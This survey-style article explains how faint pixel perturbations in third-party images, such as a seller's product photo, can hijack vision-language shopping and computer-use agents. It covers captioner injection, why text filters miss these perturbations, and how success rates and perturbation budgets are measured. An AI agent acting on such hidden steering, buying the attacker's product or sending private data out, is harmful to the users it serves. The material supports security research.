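# Imperceptible image perturbations that hijack vision-language agents, and how pixel budgets are defined and compared

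## Agents that read screens, and images made to mislead them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers turn a VLM into an agent by running it in a loop. At each step, software captures the screen, sends the screenshot to the model with the user's request, and carries out the action specified in the model's reply. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer models for this purpose, and people use such agents to fill in forms, browse websites and buy things.

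An agent that reads screenshots takes in pictures from strangers, because product photos, profile pictures and advertisements appear alongside a shop's own buttons and prices. Several research groups have shown that a person who controls one of these pictures can alter what the agent does by changing the picture's pixels by amounts the researchers consider too faint for people to notice. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and altered pictures is the *perturbation*. An attacker *hijacks* an agent by making it pursue the attacker's goal while it works for an unsuspecting user.

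### One pass through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one of five white T-shirts shown by an online shop in a browser window 1280 pixels wide and 800 high. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides what happens next into four stages. First, the software takes a screenshot and usually adds a list of the elements the agent can act on, each labelled, for example with a number. The model receives these with the user's request and writes a free-form reply, perhaps some reasoning about the shirts followed by an instruction to click element 3. A parser then extracts the command and discards the rest of the reply. Finally, the software finds the element labelled 3 and clicks it, the page changes, and the loop starts again with a new screenshot.

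Commercial systems work in much the same way. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes a loop in which the model requests a click at a pair of pixel coordinates, and the developer's application performs the click and returns the result. The loop repeats until the model answers without requesting another action. OpenAI documents a similar exchange, although it now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the interface by writing short scripts. With either method, the model still receives screenshots.

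The parser makes an attack harder because changing the model's reasoning has no effect unless the change reaches the few characters that the parser keeps. Han and colleagues traced this through the code of four agent configurations. The agents' replies averaged 88 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and only about 9.5 of them affected the action the browser performed.

Agents also differ in how much they rely on images. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the model a text outline of the page as well as screenshots, and the company advises reading the outline first because it often uses fewer tokens. An agent that picks a shirt from names and prices alone never receives any altered pixels in the product photos. It needs the photos when the user asks for something only they show, such as a particular print. Some agents instead read text from a captioner, a separate model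 that describes the page's images.

### What the seller controls

One of the five shirts belongs to a dishonest seller, whose product photo measures 226 × 226 pixels on the screen. It covers 51,076 of the screen's 1,024,000 pixels, or just under 5%. This fraction is the *area share*. The seller can only upload the photo in the ordinary way, and has no access to the site's code, the other listings, the agent or the user's request. The photo must still show the real shirt, so the seller may change each colour value only slightly. The maximum change to each colour value is a separate limit from the area share, and an attack budget has to state both.

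The set-up closely follows the published experiments. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the powers of an ordinary user of a shopping, classifieds or forum site who can alter one image of their own. The figure of "less than 5%" of the page comes from their experiment. The grid of five comes from Seip and Hein's *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026). Their seller knows the general layout of the shop but not which position the photo will occupy or which products will appear beside it, so a single altered photo has to work in all five positions. *MIRAGE* (2026) likewise treats the platform as trustworthy and confines the attacker to one region that legitimately holds third-party content.

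### Adversarial images before agents

Image classifiers, models that assign a picture one label from a fixed list, showed this weakness before agents did. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it output a chosen wrong label. Hard-to-see changes to randomly chosen photographs made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, label them "ostrich". They named the altered pictures *adversarial examples*.

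Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable to a person. The classifier still got 51% of them right, whereas adversarial changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to zero. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change, and the search finds a direction that random noise would almost never produce. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks other than the one used to compute them, an effect now known as *transfer*. Across pairs of small digit classifiers, examples computed on one network caused error rates from 2% to 87% on the other.

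In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the slow 2013 search with a single step. A network's loss measures how badly its output fits a given label, and the gradient of the loss shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase it. Their method moves every value by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss. In the best-known example, the classifier GoogLeNet labels an altered image of a panda as a "gibbon", with ε equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

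The method comes in two versions, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets side by side:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)) \quad \text{(untargeted)}$$

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t)) \quad \text{(targeted)}$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *x'* the altered one, *L* the loss, *y* the correct label and *t* the label the attacker wants. An untargeted attack raises the loss on *y* and can end in any wrong answer, while a targeted attack lowers the loss on *t*. The seller needs a targeted attack, because an untargeted one could lead the agent to buy a competitor's shirt. Theorists are still working on why small changes suffice, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

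### How hijacking differs from its relatives

The attacker's position in the shopping case is quite different from that in the panda experiment. Attacks on classifiers usually assume control of the whole input, and they end when the classifier outputs the wrong label. The seller controls a twentieth of the input, competes with four other photos and a good deal of text, and needs the effect to survive the parser. The model also doesn't have to misrecognise anything. Some of the attacker's goals that Wu and colleagues tested do resemble a classifier's error, in that the agent mistakes an item's colour or reads its price as lower than it is, and then carries out the user's request on that basis. Other goals change the task instead, for instance by having the agent post a favourable comment on the seller's product before it turns to the user's request.

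Much of the research on adversarial images for VLMs concerns jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to produce text that its developer trained it to refuse. In a jailbreak the user typically supplies the image and wants the result, whereas in a hijack the user is the victim. The hijacked agent may also do something ordinary, such as buying a T-shirt. Seip and Hein argue that filters on an agent's output are ineffective against their attack because such actions break no rule. Other hijacks are meant to cause plainly harmful acts. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) worked on image patches that make an agent controlling a whole computer write commands that its own software then executes, such as commands that send private data to the attacker. They point out that a chatbot's harmful text is usually not directly actionable.

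The third related attack is prompt injection by readable text, in which someone writes an instruction on the page and the model follows it. Anthropic warns developers that instructions on webpages or inside images may override the user's. For comparison, Seip and Hein printed "Choose this product" on the product photo. Averaged over four open-weight models, agents chose the product in 35.5% of trials, versus 83.7% with the faint perturbation. Seip and Hein do not consider the printed text a practical attack because shoppers would notice it.

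The boundary between the two blurs when an agent uses a captioner. Wu and colleagues computed perturbations that made the captioner output the attacker's sentence as its caption. The agent then reads an instruction that a person looking at the product photo can't see.

### What the attacker knows about the model

An attacker with *white-box* access to a model can read its parameters, the numbers set by training, and compute gradients through it. An attacker with *black-box* access can do neither, and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading it. If a company serves a model only over the internet, outsiders have black-box access.

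These terms describe only the attacker's preparation, not what the attacker may access later. Han and colleagues assume a seller who has a complete copy of the agent, including its code, and uses it to compute the perturbation in advance. The photo is then fixed, and the seller can neither observe nor adjust the agent that eventually processes it. Seip and Hein make the same assumption about the base model, but they also test their photos on versions that other developers have trained further. The attacker has no access to those versions, so success depends on whether the perturbation transfers to them.

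A single agent can combine open and closed models. In some of Wu and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o chose the actions, but the captioner that described images for it was open. The attacker needed gradients only through the captioner. A reported white-box attack on an agent may therefore have required access to only one component, and it is worth checking which one.

### Counting successes

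The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the agent reaches the attacker's goal, but papers differ in how they test for this. Seip and Hein count a success when the model's answer uniquely names the target product or its click lands inside the product's box. They drop the runs that yield no valid choice, usually fewer than 2%. Wu and colleagues use a script to check the website's final state or the agent's answer, for example whether the product is in the cart. Han and colleagues require the browser to execute the click on the attacker's item. They put two earlier image attacks, including Wu and colleagues', through this stricter test, and neither averaged above 17.4%. Part of the drop from the earlier results may come from having to refit both attacks to new agents and a new goal.

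An attack success rate has to be compared with a *clean baseline*, which is how often the attacker's preferred outcome occurs without any perturbation. If an agent picks among five shirts at random, it picks the attacker's shirt 20% of the time even when the photo is unaltered. An attack success rate of 20% would then mean that the perturbation had no effect.

In Seip and Hein's experiments, agents chose the target product in 20.7% of clean trials, and two attacks scored below that rate in the same shop. The black-box attack of Wu and colleagues, which computes the perturbation on separate image-and-text models, scored 19.7%. TRAP, which redraws the product photo with an image generator, scored 17.6%, so it may have made agents slightly less likely to choose the product. Seip and Hein also note that TRAP's pictures often look unnatural. The clean rate varies with the number of alternatives,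 and on a mock booking site with eight listings it fell to 11.2%. Seip and Hein's own attack scored 50.5% there, which is well below 83.7% but still more than four times the clean rate.

However, Seip and Hein found that the agents consistently favored some products over others, and the mean selection rate was near 20% only because it averaged over the favored and unfavored products. The useful baseline for an attack is therefore how often the same agent, given the same instructions, picks the same product without the attack. A 65% selection rate under attack is a large effect for a shirt the agent otherwise never picks, but almost no effect if the agent already picks it 60% of the time.

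Han and colleagues deal with the problem by keeping only tasks in which the clean run succeeded and chose an item other than the attacker's target, so every successful attack counts as a switch. This sets the baseline to zero if the agent would choose the same way in a second clean run, but a model that samples its replies may not. Wu and colleagues give the attacker's goal and the user's goal different success criteria, so finishing the user's task does not by itself count as a successful attack. They also report a "benign success rate", which measures how often the agent completes the user's task when there is no attack and should not be confused with a clean baseline for the attacker's goal.

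The meaning of a reported success rate depends on the method used. Seip and Hein's 83.7% includes trials that the seller would have won without the perturbation. If the perturbation lost none of those, it won the seller about 79% of the remaining trials (63.0 of a possible 79.3 percentage points). That 79% is the figure to compare with the 91.9% that Han and colleagues report for their own attack.

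## How the pixels of a page reach the model

The seller uploads a picture file, but the language model inside the agent works only with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Several programs process the picture in between, and a faint change to its pixels has to survive all of them.

### From the uploaded photo to the screenshot

The browser decodes the seller's file, scales the picture to fit the shop's layout, and draws it among the other listings. A photo uploaded at 1,000 pixels wide shrinks to 226 pixels. The agent's software then captures the window as a grid of 1280 × 800 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. The grid does not record which pixels came from the seller's photo.

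The software may have to shrink the screenshot as well, because models accept images only up to a certain size. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives limits of 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total for the Claude 4.6 models, and 2,576 pixels and 3.75 million for Claude Opus 4.7. The example page fits within both sets of limits, and its size, 1280 × 800, is one of two that Anthropic recommends for web applications. But on a high-density laptop display, a screenshot of the same window can be 2560 × 1600, or about 4.1 million pixels, which exceeds the total allowed for either. Anthropic's servers used to shrink such screenshots, but with the current version of the computer use tool they reject them, so developers resize the images in their own code.

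### From pixels to visual tokens

Qwen3-VL is a family of open-weight vision-language models from Alibaba's Qwen Team. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), each model consists of a vision encoder, a small network called the merger, and a large language model.

Before the encoder runs, a preprocessor converts each colour value *v* from the 0–255 scale to a number between −1 and 1, using the formula (*v*/255 − 0.5)/0.5. Changing a colour value by 1 in the screenshot changes the encoder's input by about 0.008. The preprocessor also cuts the image into square patches. *preprocessor config*, a settings file for Qwen3-VL's image processor, sets the patch size at 16 pixels a side, which gives 80 × 50 = 4,000 patches for the example page.

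The encoder turns every patch into a vector that describes what the patch contains. It is a transformer, the same general kind of network as the language model, so each patch's vector also depends on other patches. The merger then takes the vectors of a 2 × 2 group of neighbouring patches and computes a single vector from them, of the same length as the vectors the language model uses for text. This vector is a *visual token*. Each one stands for a block of 32 × 32 pixels, so a page of height *H* and width *W* gives

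$$N = \frac{H}{32} \times \frac{W}{32} = \frac{800}{32} \times \frac{1280}{32} = 25 \times 40 = 1000$$

visual tokens. Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding (Qwen-VL)* uses the same formula for billing, after rounding each side of the image to the nearest multiple of 32, and adds two tokens that mark the beginning and end of the image. Alibaba has since moved Qwen3-VL to its list of older models, but Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models*, which covers the newer Qwen3.6 series, gives an identical formula.

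The thousand visual tokens enter the language model in one sequence with the text tokens of the user's request, and the same layers process both. Qwen3-VL also has a second path for the image, called DeepStack, which takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder, passes them through separate mergers, and adds the results to the language model's internal values in its first three layers. This doesn't lengthen the sequence, but it means the seller's photo enters the language model at four depths instead of one.

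Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) point out in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* that, in this design, each position in the token sequence always corresponds to the same block of the image, whatever the image shows, as long as the image size stays the same. An attacker who knows where a picture will appear on the screen can therefore work out which tokens it will produce.

### The photo's share of the tokens

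The seller's photo is 226 × 226 pixels, or 51,076 in total, enough for about 50 blocks of 1,024, but it rarely lines up with the grid. In most positions, it contains 36 whole blocks and overlaps 28 more at its edges. The seller therefore supplies all the pixels behind 36 tokens and some of the pixels behind another 28. The shop's background or a neighbouring listing supplies the rest. If the agent scrolls by ten pixels, the photo's pixels fall into different blocks, so a perturbation that works for only one alignment is of little use to a seller who can't control the scrolling.

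These numbers are particular to Qwen3-VL. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, uses blocks of 28 × 28 pixels. Neither 1280 nor 800 is a multiple of 28, so the software first stretches the page slightly, to 1288 × 812, which gives 1,334 tokens for the page and about 67 for the photo. Google's Gemma 3 is much coarser. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how it averages the 4,096 patches of an 896 × 896 image down to 256 tokens. If an agent squeezed the whole example page into one such image, the photo would get about 13. Models of the InternVL family divide a large image into tiles, and *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) notes that their token count therefore rises by a whole tile at a time, whereas Qwen's follows the image size in small steps. The photo covers just under 5% of the page in every case, but the number of tokens that represent it varies severalfold.

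Fifty text tokens are enough to state an instruction. English averages roughly three-quarters of a word per token, so fifty tokens hold a sentence or two, and the user's request for a white T-shirt needs fewer. Visual tokens can also carry written language, since VLMs read text in pictures. *VTCBench* (2025) tests how well VLMs understand long documents supplied as images.

The comparison gives only a rough idea of how much room the attacker has. Visual tokens give the attacker more freedom than text, because a visual token can be any vector the encoder and merger can produce, while a text token has to come from a fixed vocabulary. But the attacker can reach only the vectors that a faint change to a photo of a shirt will produce, and the token count doesn't measure how many of those are useful. An attack may also work without spelling out an instruction, by making the language model attend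 more to the photo's tokens than to those of the other listings.

### What agents receive besides the screenshot

Most agents give the model some text about the page along with the picture. This text matters for security because an outsider may be able to change it, either by typing or, in some designs, by altering the pixels of a photo. The four common arrangements differ as follows for a seller who controls a product's photo, name and description.

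| What the model receives | What the seller can change through the photo's pixels | What the seller can change by typing |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | The photo's area in the image | The product's name and description as they appear in the image |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes | The photo's area, except where a box or number covers it; possibly the list of boxes, if software derives it from the image | The name and description in the image, and often in the list of boxes |
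| Screenshot with accessibility tree | The photo's area in the image, and nothing in the tree | The name and description in both the image and the tree |
| Screenshot with captions | The photo's area in the image, and the photo's caption | The name and description in the image and in any page text the agent receives |

To add numbered boxes, a program called a screen parser finds the elements the agent can act on and draws a labelled box around each. In the agents that Aichberger and colleagues attacked, the parser worked from the screenshot and also produced a text list of each element's type, description and position. The parser draws its boxes on top of the screenshot, so the attacker can't alter the pixels beneath them, and Aichberger and colleagues placed their perturbations only where no box crossed the picture. They also required the parser to return the same boxes and text for the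 altered screen as for the original, because a perturbation computed for one set of boxes might fail if it caused the parser to draw a different set.

Han and colleagues point out that the same listing may be element 3 on one visit and element 7 on the next, because the shop reorders its products or loads an extra banner. On the second visit, a photo trained to make the model answer "3" would send the click to another seller's shirt. The perturbation therefore has to make the model choose whichever number the software has assigned to the seller's item.

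An accessibility tree is a text outline of the page that browsers build for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. It lists links, buttons and text fields with their names. A photo usually appears only as alternative text, a short description from the page's code, so altering the pixels doesn't change the tree. Han and colleagues still consider agents that use these trees vulnerable, because on pages full of pictures the model also needs the screenshot to tell similar items apart.

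### What current products send to the model

Anthropic's computer use tool belongs in the first row of the table. Besides receiving full screenshots, the model can zoom in on one region of the display, which the developer's software captures at full resolution and returns as a separate image. Zooming can increase the seller's area share. If the agent zooms in on the T-shirt to check its print, the photo goes from a twentieth of the image to nearly all of it.

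The screenshots also stay in the model's input after the agent has moved on. Anthropic says each one uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens and that they accumulate in long tasks. Developers can delete old ones, but Anthropic advises against this for its newest models because deleting a screenshot invalidates later parts of the model's recorded reasoning. An altered photo that appeared once, in a list of search results, may therefore still be in the input several pages later.

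Anthropic's browser use tool supplies a text outline of the page alongside screenshots. Each link, button and text box in the outline has a reference, so the model can click a link without first finding it in a picture. Other tools make text the default. Playwright, a widely used browser automation program, offers AI models a connection that works from the accessibility tree. Its documentation presents screenshots as a complement, and developers can switch off image responses. OpenClaw's *Browser agent tools* describes a single browser tool that lets an agent request either an outline of the page's elements or a screenshot.

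So whether the seller's pixels reach the model can depend on what the agent decides to request for a particular task. The studies of image attacks assume that they do. Wu and colleagues, for instance, started every trial on the page with the altered picture, because a success rate would mean little if the agent never encountered the picture.

### How a captioner turns pixels into text

In an agent with a captioner, the software inserts the captions into the main model's text input. Developers add captioners because they tend to improve performance on ordinary tasks.

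A captioner changes the seller's position in two ways. First, the seller controls every pixel of the captioner's input, because the captioner receives the photo by itself, while the main model receives a whole page of which the photo is a twentieth. The "less than 5%" in Wu and colleagues' description of their attack is a share of the screenshot, but they computed the perturbation on the captioner, where the photo made up 100% of the input.

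The captioner also passes the attacker's sentence to the main model as ordinary text, so the perturbation does not have to be tailored to the main model. Wu and colleagues conclude that an open captioner gives an attacker who controls an image the same influence as one who controls text. In their tests, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's text. The main model may still ignore an instruction in the caption, just as it may ignore one typed into a product description.

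This route is easiest when the attacker can compute gradients through the captioner. Wu and colleagues consider this likely in practice, because components that prepare the input often run on the user's side, where developers tend to use open-weight models. If a closed model writes the captions, the attacker has to craft the perturbation on other models and rely on it transferring. An altered image may also change the text an agent receives wherever other software derives text from pixels. Han and colleagues, for example, mention agents that get their descriptions of page elements from text recognition or from a model.

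### Why text filters miss the perturbation

A common protection against prompt injection is a filter that scans a page's text for anything resembling an instruction to the agent. Aichberger and colleagues consider these filters increasingly effective against written attacks, and give this as a reason for attackers to turn to images.

The text filter takes in strings of characters, such as the page's code, the accessibility tree or a product description. All of those strings can stay the same when the seller swaps the original photo for the altered one, including the file name, the alternative text and the listing's description of a white T-shirt. Running text recognition on the photo wouldn't help much, because the perturbation doesn't draw any letters. The attacker's influence first appears in the list of visual tokens, which a text filter doesn't process.

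If an agent uses a captioner, a developer can run a text filter on the captions as well as on the page. The filter would probably catch a caption that gives the agent orders. But a caption that only gets a shirt's colour wrong contains nothing suspicious, and Wu and colleagues' attack goals include false details like this.

Filters can check images as well as text. Anthropic runs classifiers on what its computer use tool returns, including screenshots, and lists manipulated images among the things that could carry adversarial instructions. A classifier that takes the screenshot as input receives the altered pixels, though it may not detect the alteration.

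### How rounding and resizing restrict the attacker

The search for a perturbation works with fractional changes, such as raising one blue value by 0.4 and lowering another by 2.7. Screenshots store only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding removes the first change and turns the second into a decrease of 3. If the amplitude bound, the most that any colour value may change, is 8/255, each value can still take up to 17 levels, from 8 below the original to 8 above it. At 1/255, as Zhang and colleagues note, a value can only go down by 1, stay the same or go up by 1. Aichberger and colleagues deal with this by rounding after every step of the search, so that the next step starts from an image that a screenshot can store.

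Resizing is harder for an attacker to plan for. When software shrinks an image, it computes each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. Suppose the software halves the width and height of an image from the high-density display described earlier by averaging each 2 × 2 square of pixels. A perturbation that raises all four values in a square by 8 steps comes through in full, but one that raises two values by 8 and lowers the other two by 8 leaves the average unchanged and doesn't reach the model. The attacker therefore has to use patterns coarse enough to survive the averaging, which rules out many perturbations that the amplitude bound would allow.

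Attackers can account for resizing when they compute a perturbation. To do this, Aichberger and colleagues replaced the agent's resizing function with a differentiable approximation, and Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the whole preprocessing of each model they attacked. This works as long as the attacker knows how the agent will resize the picture. Zhang and colleagues tested their pictures at the resolution they had optimised them for, and they note that their results leave out whatever extra amplitude a picture would need to withstand rescaling or compression.

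A real seller knows much less, since the user's screen might be any size. Anthropic's sample code, for example, scales a display of 1512 × 982 pixels by about 0.88, which would reduce a 226-pixel photo to 199 pixels and blend its pixels unevenly. The averaging method varies too. Anthropic found that click accuracy was the same with several common resizing algorithms, and it tells developers to use whichever is convenient. But the algorithms don't produce identical pixels, so a seller has to find a perturbation that works across a range of sizes and methods, or accept that it will fail on some users' machines.

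## What a perturbation budget measures

The shirt seller faces two limits, one on which colour values may change and one on how far each may move. Aichberger and colleagues put both into one definition. Suppose the screenshot is *H* pixels high and *W* pixels wide, with three colour values per pixel, and *R* is the set of colour values that the attacker controls. In slightly simplified notation, the permitted perturbations are

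$$\Delta_R^{\epsilon} = \left\{\, \delta \in \mathbb{Z}^{H \times W \times 3} \;:\; \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin R, \quad |\delta_i| \le 255\,\epsilon \text{ for } i \in R \,\right\}$$

Each δᵢ is the change to one colour value, counted in steps of the 0–255 scale. ℤ restricts it to whole numbers because a screenshot stores colour values as whole numbers. The altered values also have to stay between 0 and 255, which leaves the seller of a white T-shirt much less room to alter its photo. At ε = 16/255, a mid-grey value can take 33 levels, but a value already at 255 can only go down, which leaves 17.

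Many papers use "budget" to mean ε alone, including *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) and *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023). The second paper reserves "strength" for the number of times the attacker may query the model. Both papers concern classifiers, where the attacker usually controls the whole image and there is no region to report. With an agent, "a budget of 8/255" could describe one perturbed icon or an entire perturbed screen.

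### Four measures of size

The definition above limits the largest single change, which is only one of several ways to measure a perturbation. A norm is a rule that turns a long list of changes into one number for their overall size. Four of them are common in this field:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}$$

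The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any value. If this norm is bounded by ε, the attacker can change every value in the region, but none by more than ε.

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so altering one value by 100 steps counts the same as altering a hundred values by one step each. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, which is 100 for the single large change but only 10 for the hundred small ones. Bounds on either norm allow a drastic change to a few values as long as the rest stay nearly the same. *SoK* (2020), a survey of methods for proving that a model resists such attacks, found only ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ in the norm-bounded attacks it covered.

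The ℓ0 "norm" counts the values that change. It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same. A bound on it limits how many values can change, but not how much each one changes. It heavily penalises small changes spread over many values, such as the seller's, because a change of one step counts as much as a change from black to white. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) suggests it for data whose features are either on or off, where a slight change has no meaning.

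No fixed factor converts one of these measures into another. If each of an image's *n* values changes by ε, the ℓ2 size is ε√*n*, which grows with the image, while the ℓ∞ size stays at ε. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand any perturbation with an ℓ2 size up to 1.5. An attack with an ℓ∞ size below 0.1 can exceed that limit, even though 0.1 is the smaller number, because changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 size of about 5.5. Carlini and colleagues say that researchers could learn something useful from such an attack, but that it would not break the defence, because the claim does not cover it.

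Researchers can either fix ε and count how often the attack succeeds, or search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds and report its norm. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the resulting perturbations "constrained" and "optimized", respectively. The 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge used the second method, ranking defences by the average ℓ2 distance an attacker needed to defeat them, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). The agent studies fix ε in advance, so the values they report are upper limits on perturbation size, and a smaller perturbation might have worked as well.

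### The example page in numbers

The seller's photo has 226 × 226 × 3 = 153,228 colour values. If each changes by the full 16 steps, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation on a scale from 0 to 1 is

$$\frac{16}{255}\sqrt{153{,}228} \approx 0.0627 \times 391.4 \approx 24.6$$

The whole page has 3,072,000 colour values. Spreading a perturbation of the same ℓ2 size evenly over all of them would change each by 24.6/√3,072,000 ≈ 0.014, or about 3.6 steps. The average change per value is lower, at most 0.8 steps, because the photo covers just under 5% of the page and the rest doesn't change. A researcher could therefore accurately report the same perturbation as 16, 3.6 or 0.8 steps. For an area share *a*, the two page-wide figures are ε√*a* and ε*a*, and both shrink if the researcher captures a bigger screen around the same photo.

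The table compares the seller's perturbation with three other changes to the same page, each at its largest permitted size.

| Change to the page | Pixels changed | Largest change (steps) | ℓ2 size (0–1 scale) | Average over the page (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint change to the whole page | 1,024,000 | 16 | 110 | 16 |
| Faint change to the photo only | 51,076 | 16 | 24.6 | 0.8 |
| Unrestricted patch over the photo | 51,076 | 255 | 391 | 12.7 |
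| Solid black square, 14 × 14 pixels, on pure white | 196 | 255 | 24.2 | 0.05 |

The black square has almost the same ℓ2 size as the faint perturbation and a far lower average, yet anyone would see it at once on a white T-shirt. Only the ℓ∞ column reflects this difference in visibility. But that column gives the same value, 16, for the seller's photo and for a perturbation of the entire page, although the second attacker controls twenty times as many pixels. An area share doesn't measure strength, so "less than 5% of the pixels" is equally true of the faint photo, the unrestricted patch and the black square.

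Aichberger and colleagues report perturbation as an average over the whole page. Their patch on a social media page was 900 × 900 pixels in a 3239 × 2159 screenshot, or about 11.6% of the screen, and they give an average maximum perturbation of 1.16% of the colour range. Inside the patch, though, the bound was 25/255, or 9.8% of the range. The gap is wider for their patch on a desktop background, where the page-wide average is 0.15%. They also reduced the permitted change towards the corners of that patch, so that it averaged about 3/255 there, but it could still approach 25/255 near the centre. Both averages are correct, but they spread the change over the whole screen, while a person looking at the picture sees it concentrated in the patch.

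### Faint or visible, everywhere or in one place

Researchers have studied all four kinds of change in the table, and a result for one kind does not carry over to the others.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) could change every pixel of an image, but only slightly, and they printed the altered images and photographed them with a phone. They contrast this with a study by Sharif and colleagues, who attacked face recognition by printing patterns on the frames of a pair of glasses. Sharif and colleagues could change only the pixels on the frames, but by any amount. In the table's terms, the glasses are an unrestricted patch. Stickers on a stop sign are another example, and if they are small enough to change only a few pixels, an ℓ0 bound would describe them.

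The seller's attack combines the two restrictions, which makes it harder than an attack under either one alone. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which studies objects in front of a camera, also treats whole-image and patch perturbations as separate threat models, and it keeps both within a small ℓ∞ bound. It notes that earlier attacks on physical objects often dropped the bound and produced obvious or strange patterns. It is therefore worth checking whether an "adversarial patch" in a paper on agents has any amplitude bound.

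### Where 16/255, 8/255 and 4/255 came from

The figure of 16 goes back to experiments by Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. They perturbed all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at values of ε from 2 to 128 steps. At the upper end, their fastest method made the pictures unrecognisable even to people. They limited the rest of their work to 16 steps or fewer because they judged that such perturbations look like "a small noise (if perceived at all)", and because the attacks still caused plenty of errors within that range, a reason unrelated to human eyesight.

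The NIPS 2017 competition then spread the number. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers assigned each batch of 100 images a limit drawn at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and forced every submitted image back within its limit before testing it. The final round had 156 attacks and 107 defences, all built around those four values. *CAAD 2018* (2018) sets out the rules of a later contest, which again allowed between 4 and 16 steps, now with the stated purpose of making the distortions visually imperceptible. In 2025, Wu and colleagues cited the 2016 work for "a common imperceptibility standard". The number had stayed the same for nine years, but its description had changed from "small noise" to "imperceptible". The convention does not establish whether people notice a change of this size, which has to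 be tested.

The use of 8/255 comes largely from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which trained classifiers to withstand perturbations of up to 8 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour photographs. For handwritten digits, it used a bound of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, which is more than 76 steps. An ε that suits one kind of picture can be far too high or too low for another, and no one derived any of these values for product photos on a shopping page.

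The lowest setting in both contests was 4/255, which has since served as a rough floor. Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers rarely test below it when they try to make a VLM mistake one picture for another. They test from 1/255 upwards to find out whether the models really withstand weaker perturbations or whether earlier attacks were just not good enough.

Seip and Hein chose 8/255 for their product photos after surveying the budgets others had used. They found 8/255 to 16/255 in attacks on VLMs and agents, and 1/255 to 8/255 in earlier work on classifiers and related models. They count Aichberger and colleagues among the attacks on VLMs and agents, although the bound in that paper is 25/255. Aichberger and colleagues justify 25/255 by citing the adversarial-examples literature, where the usual ceiling is 16/255.

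Wu and colleagues write their bound as 16/256, which can be slightly confusing. An 8-bit colour value has 256 levels but only 255 steps between the lowest and the highest, so 16/256 of the range is 15.94 steps. Read strictly, the bound allows only 15 whole steps instead of 16, but the difference is too small to affect a comparison between studies. Their phrase "magnitude 16/256 pixels" is more likely to mislead, since it sounds like a count of pixels when the number limits how much each colour value can change.

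Confusing the scales would matter more. Some papers give ε in steps, such as 8 or 16, and others give it as a fraction between 0 and 1. Qwen3-VL's preprocessor converts colours to a range from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide. A limit of 0.063 would allow 16 steps in the screenshot if a program applied it before that conversion, but only 8 if it applied it afterwards.

### What else a budget should state

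Two attackers with the same ε and area share can still differ greatly in what they can do. Carlini and colleagues recommend that every study state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Studies of attacks on agents should report several of these details alongside ε and area share.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. The distinction between white-box and black-box access is too coarse here, because black-box attackers have different levels of access. The organisers of the 2017 competition separate those who can test inputs on the model and see its answers from those who cannot, and who must build a perturbation that fools most models without testing it on the target. If the attacker can send queries, the budget should include their number. Some queries are realistic, since a seller targeting a commercial shopping agent could run it on the shop as an ordinary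 customer and watch what it buys. Each query, however, takes time and costs money.

Control over position also varies between studies. Seip and Hein give their seller none. In the experiments of Aichberger and colleagues, the desktop patch always sat at the centre of the background, with no icon covering it, and the social media post with the altered picture always came first in the feed. Neither ε nor the area share measures the advantage of knowing the position.

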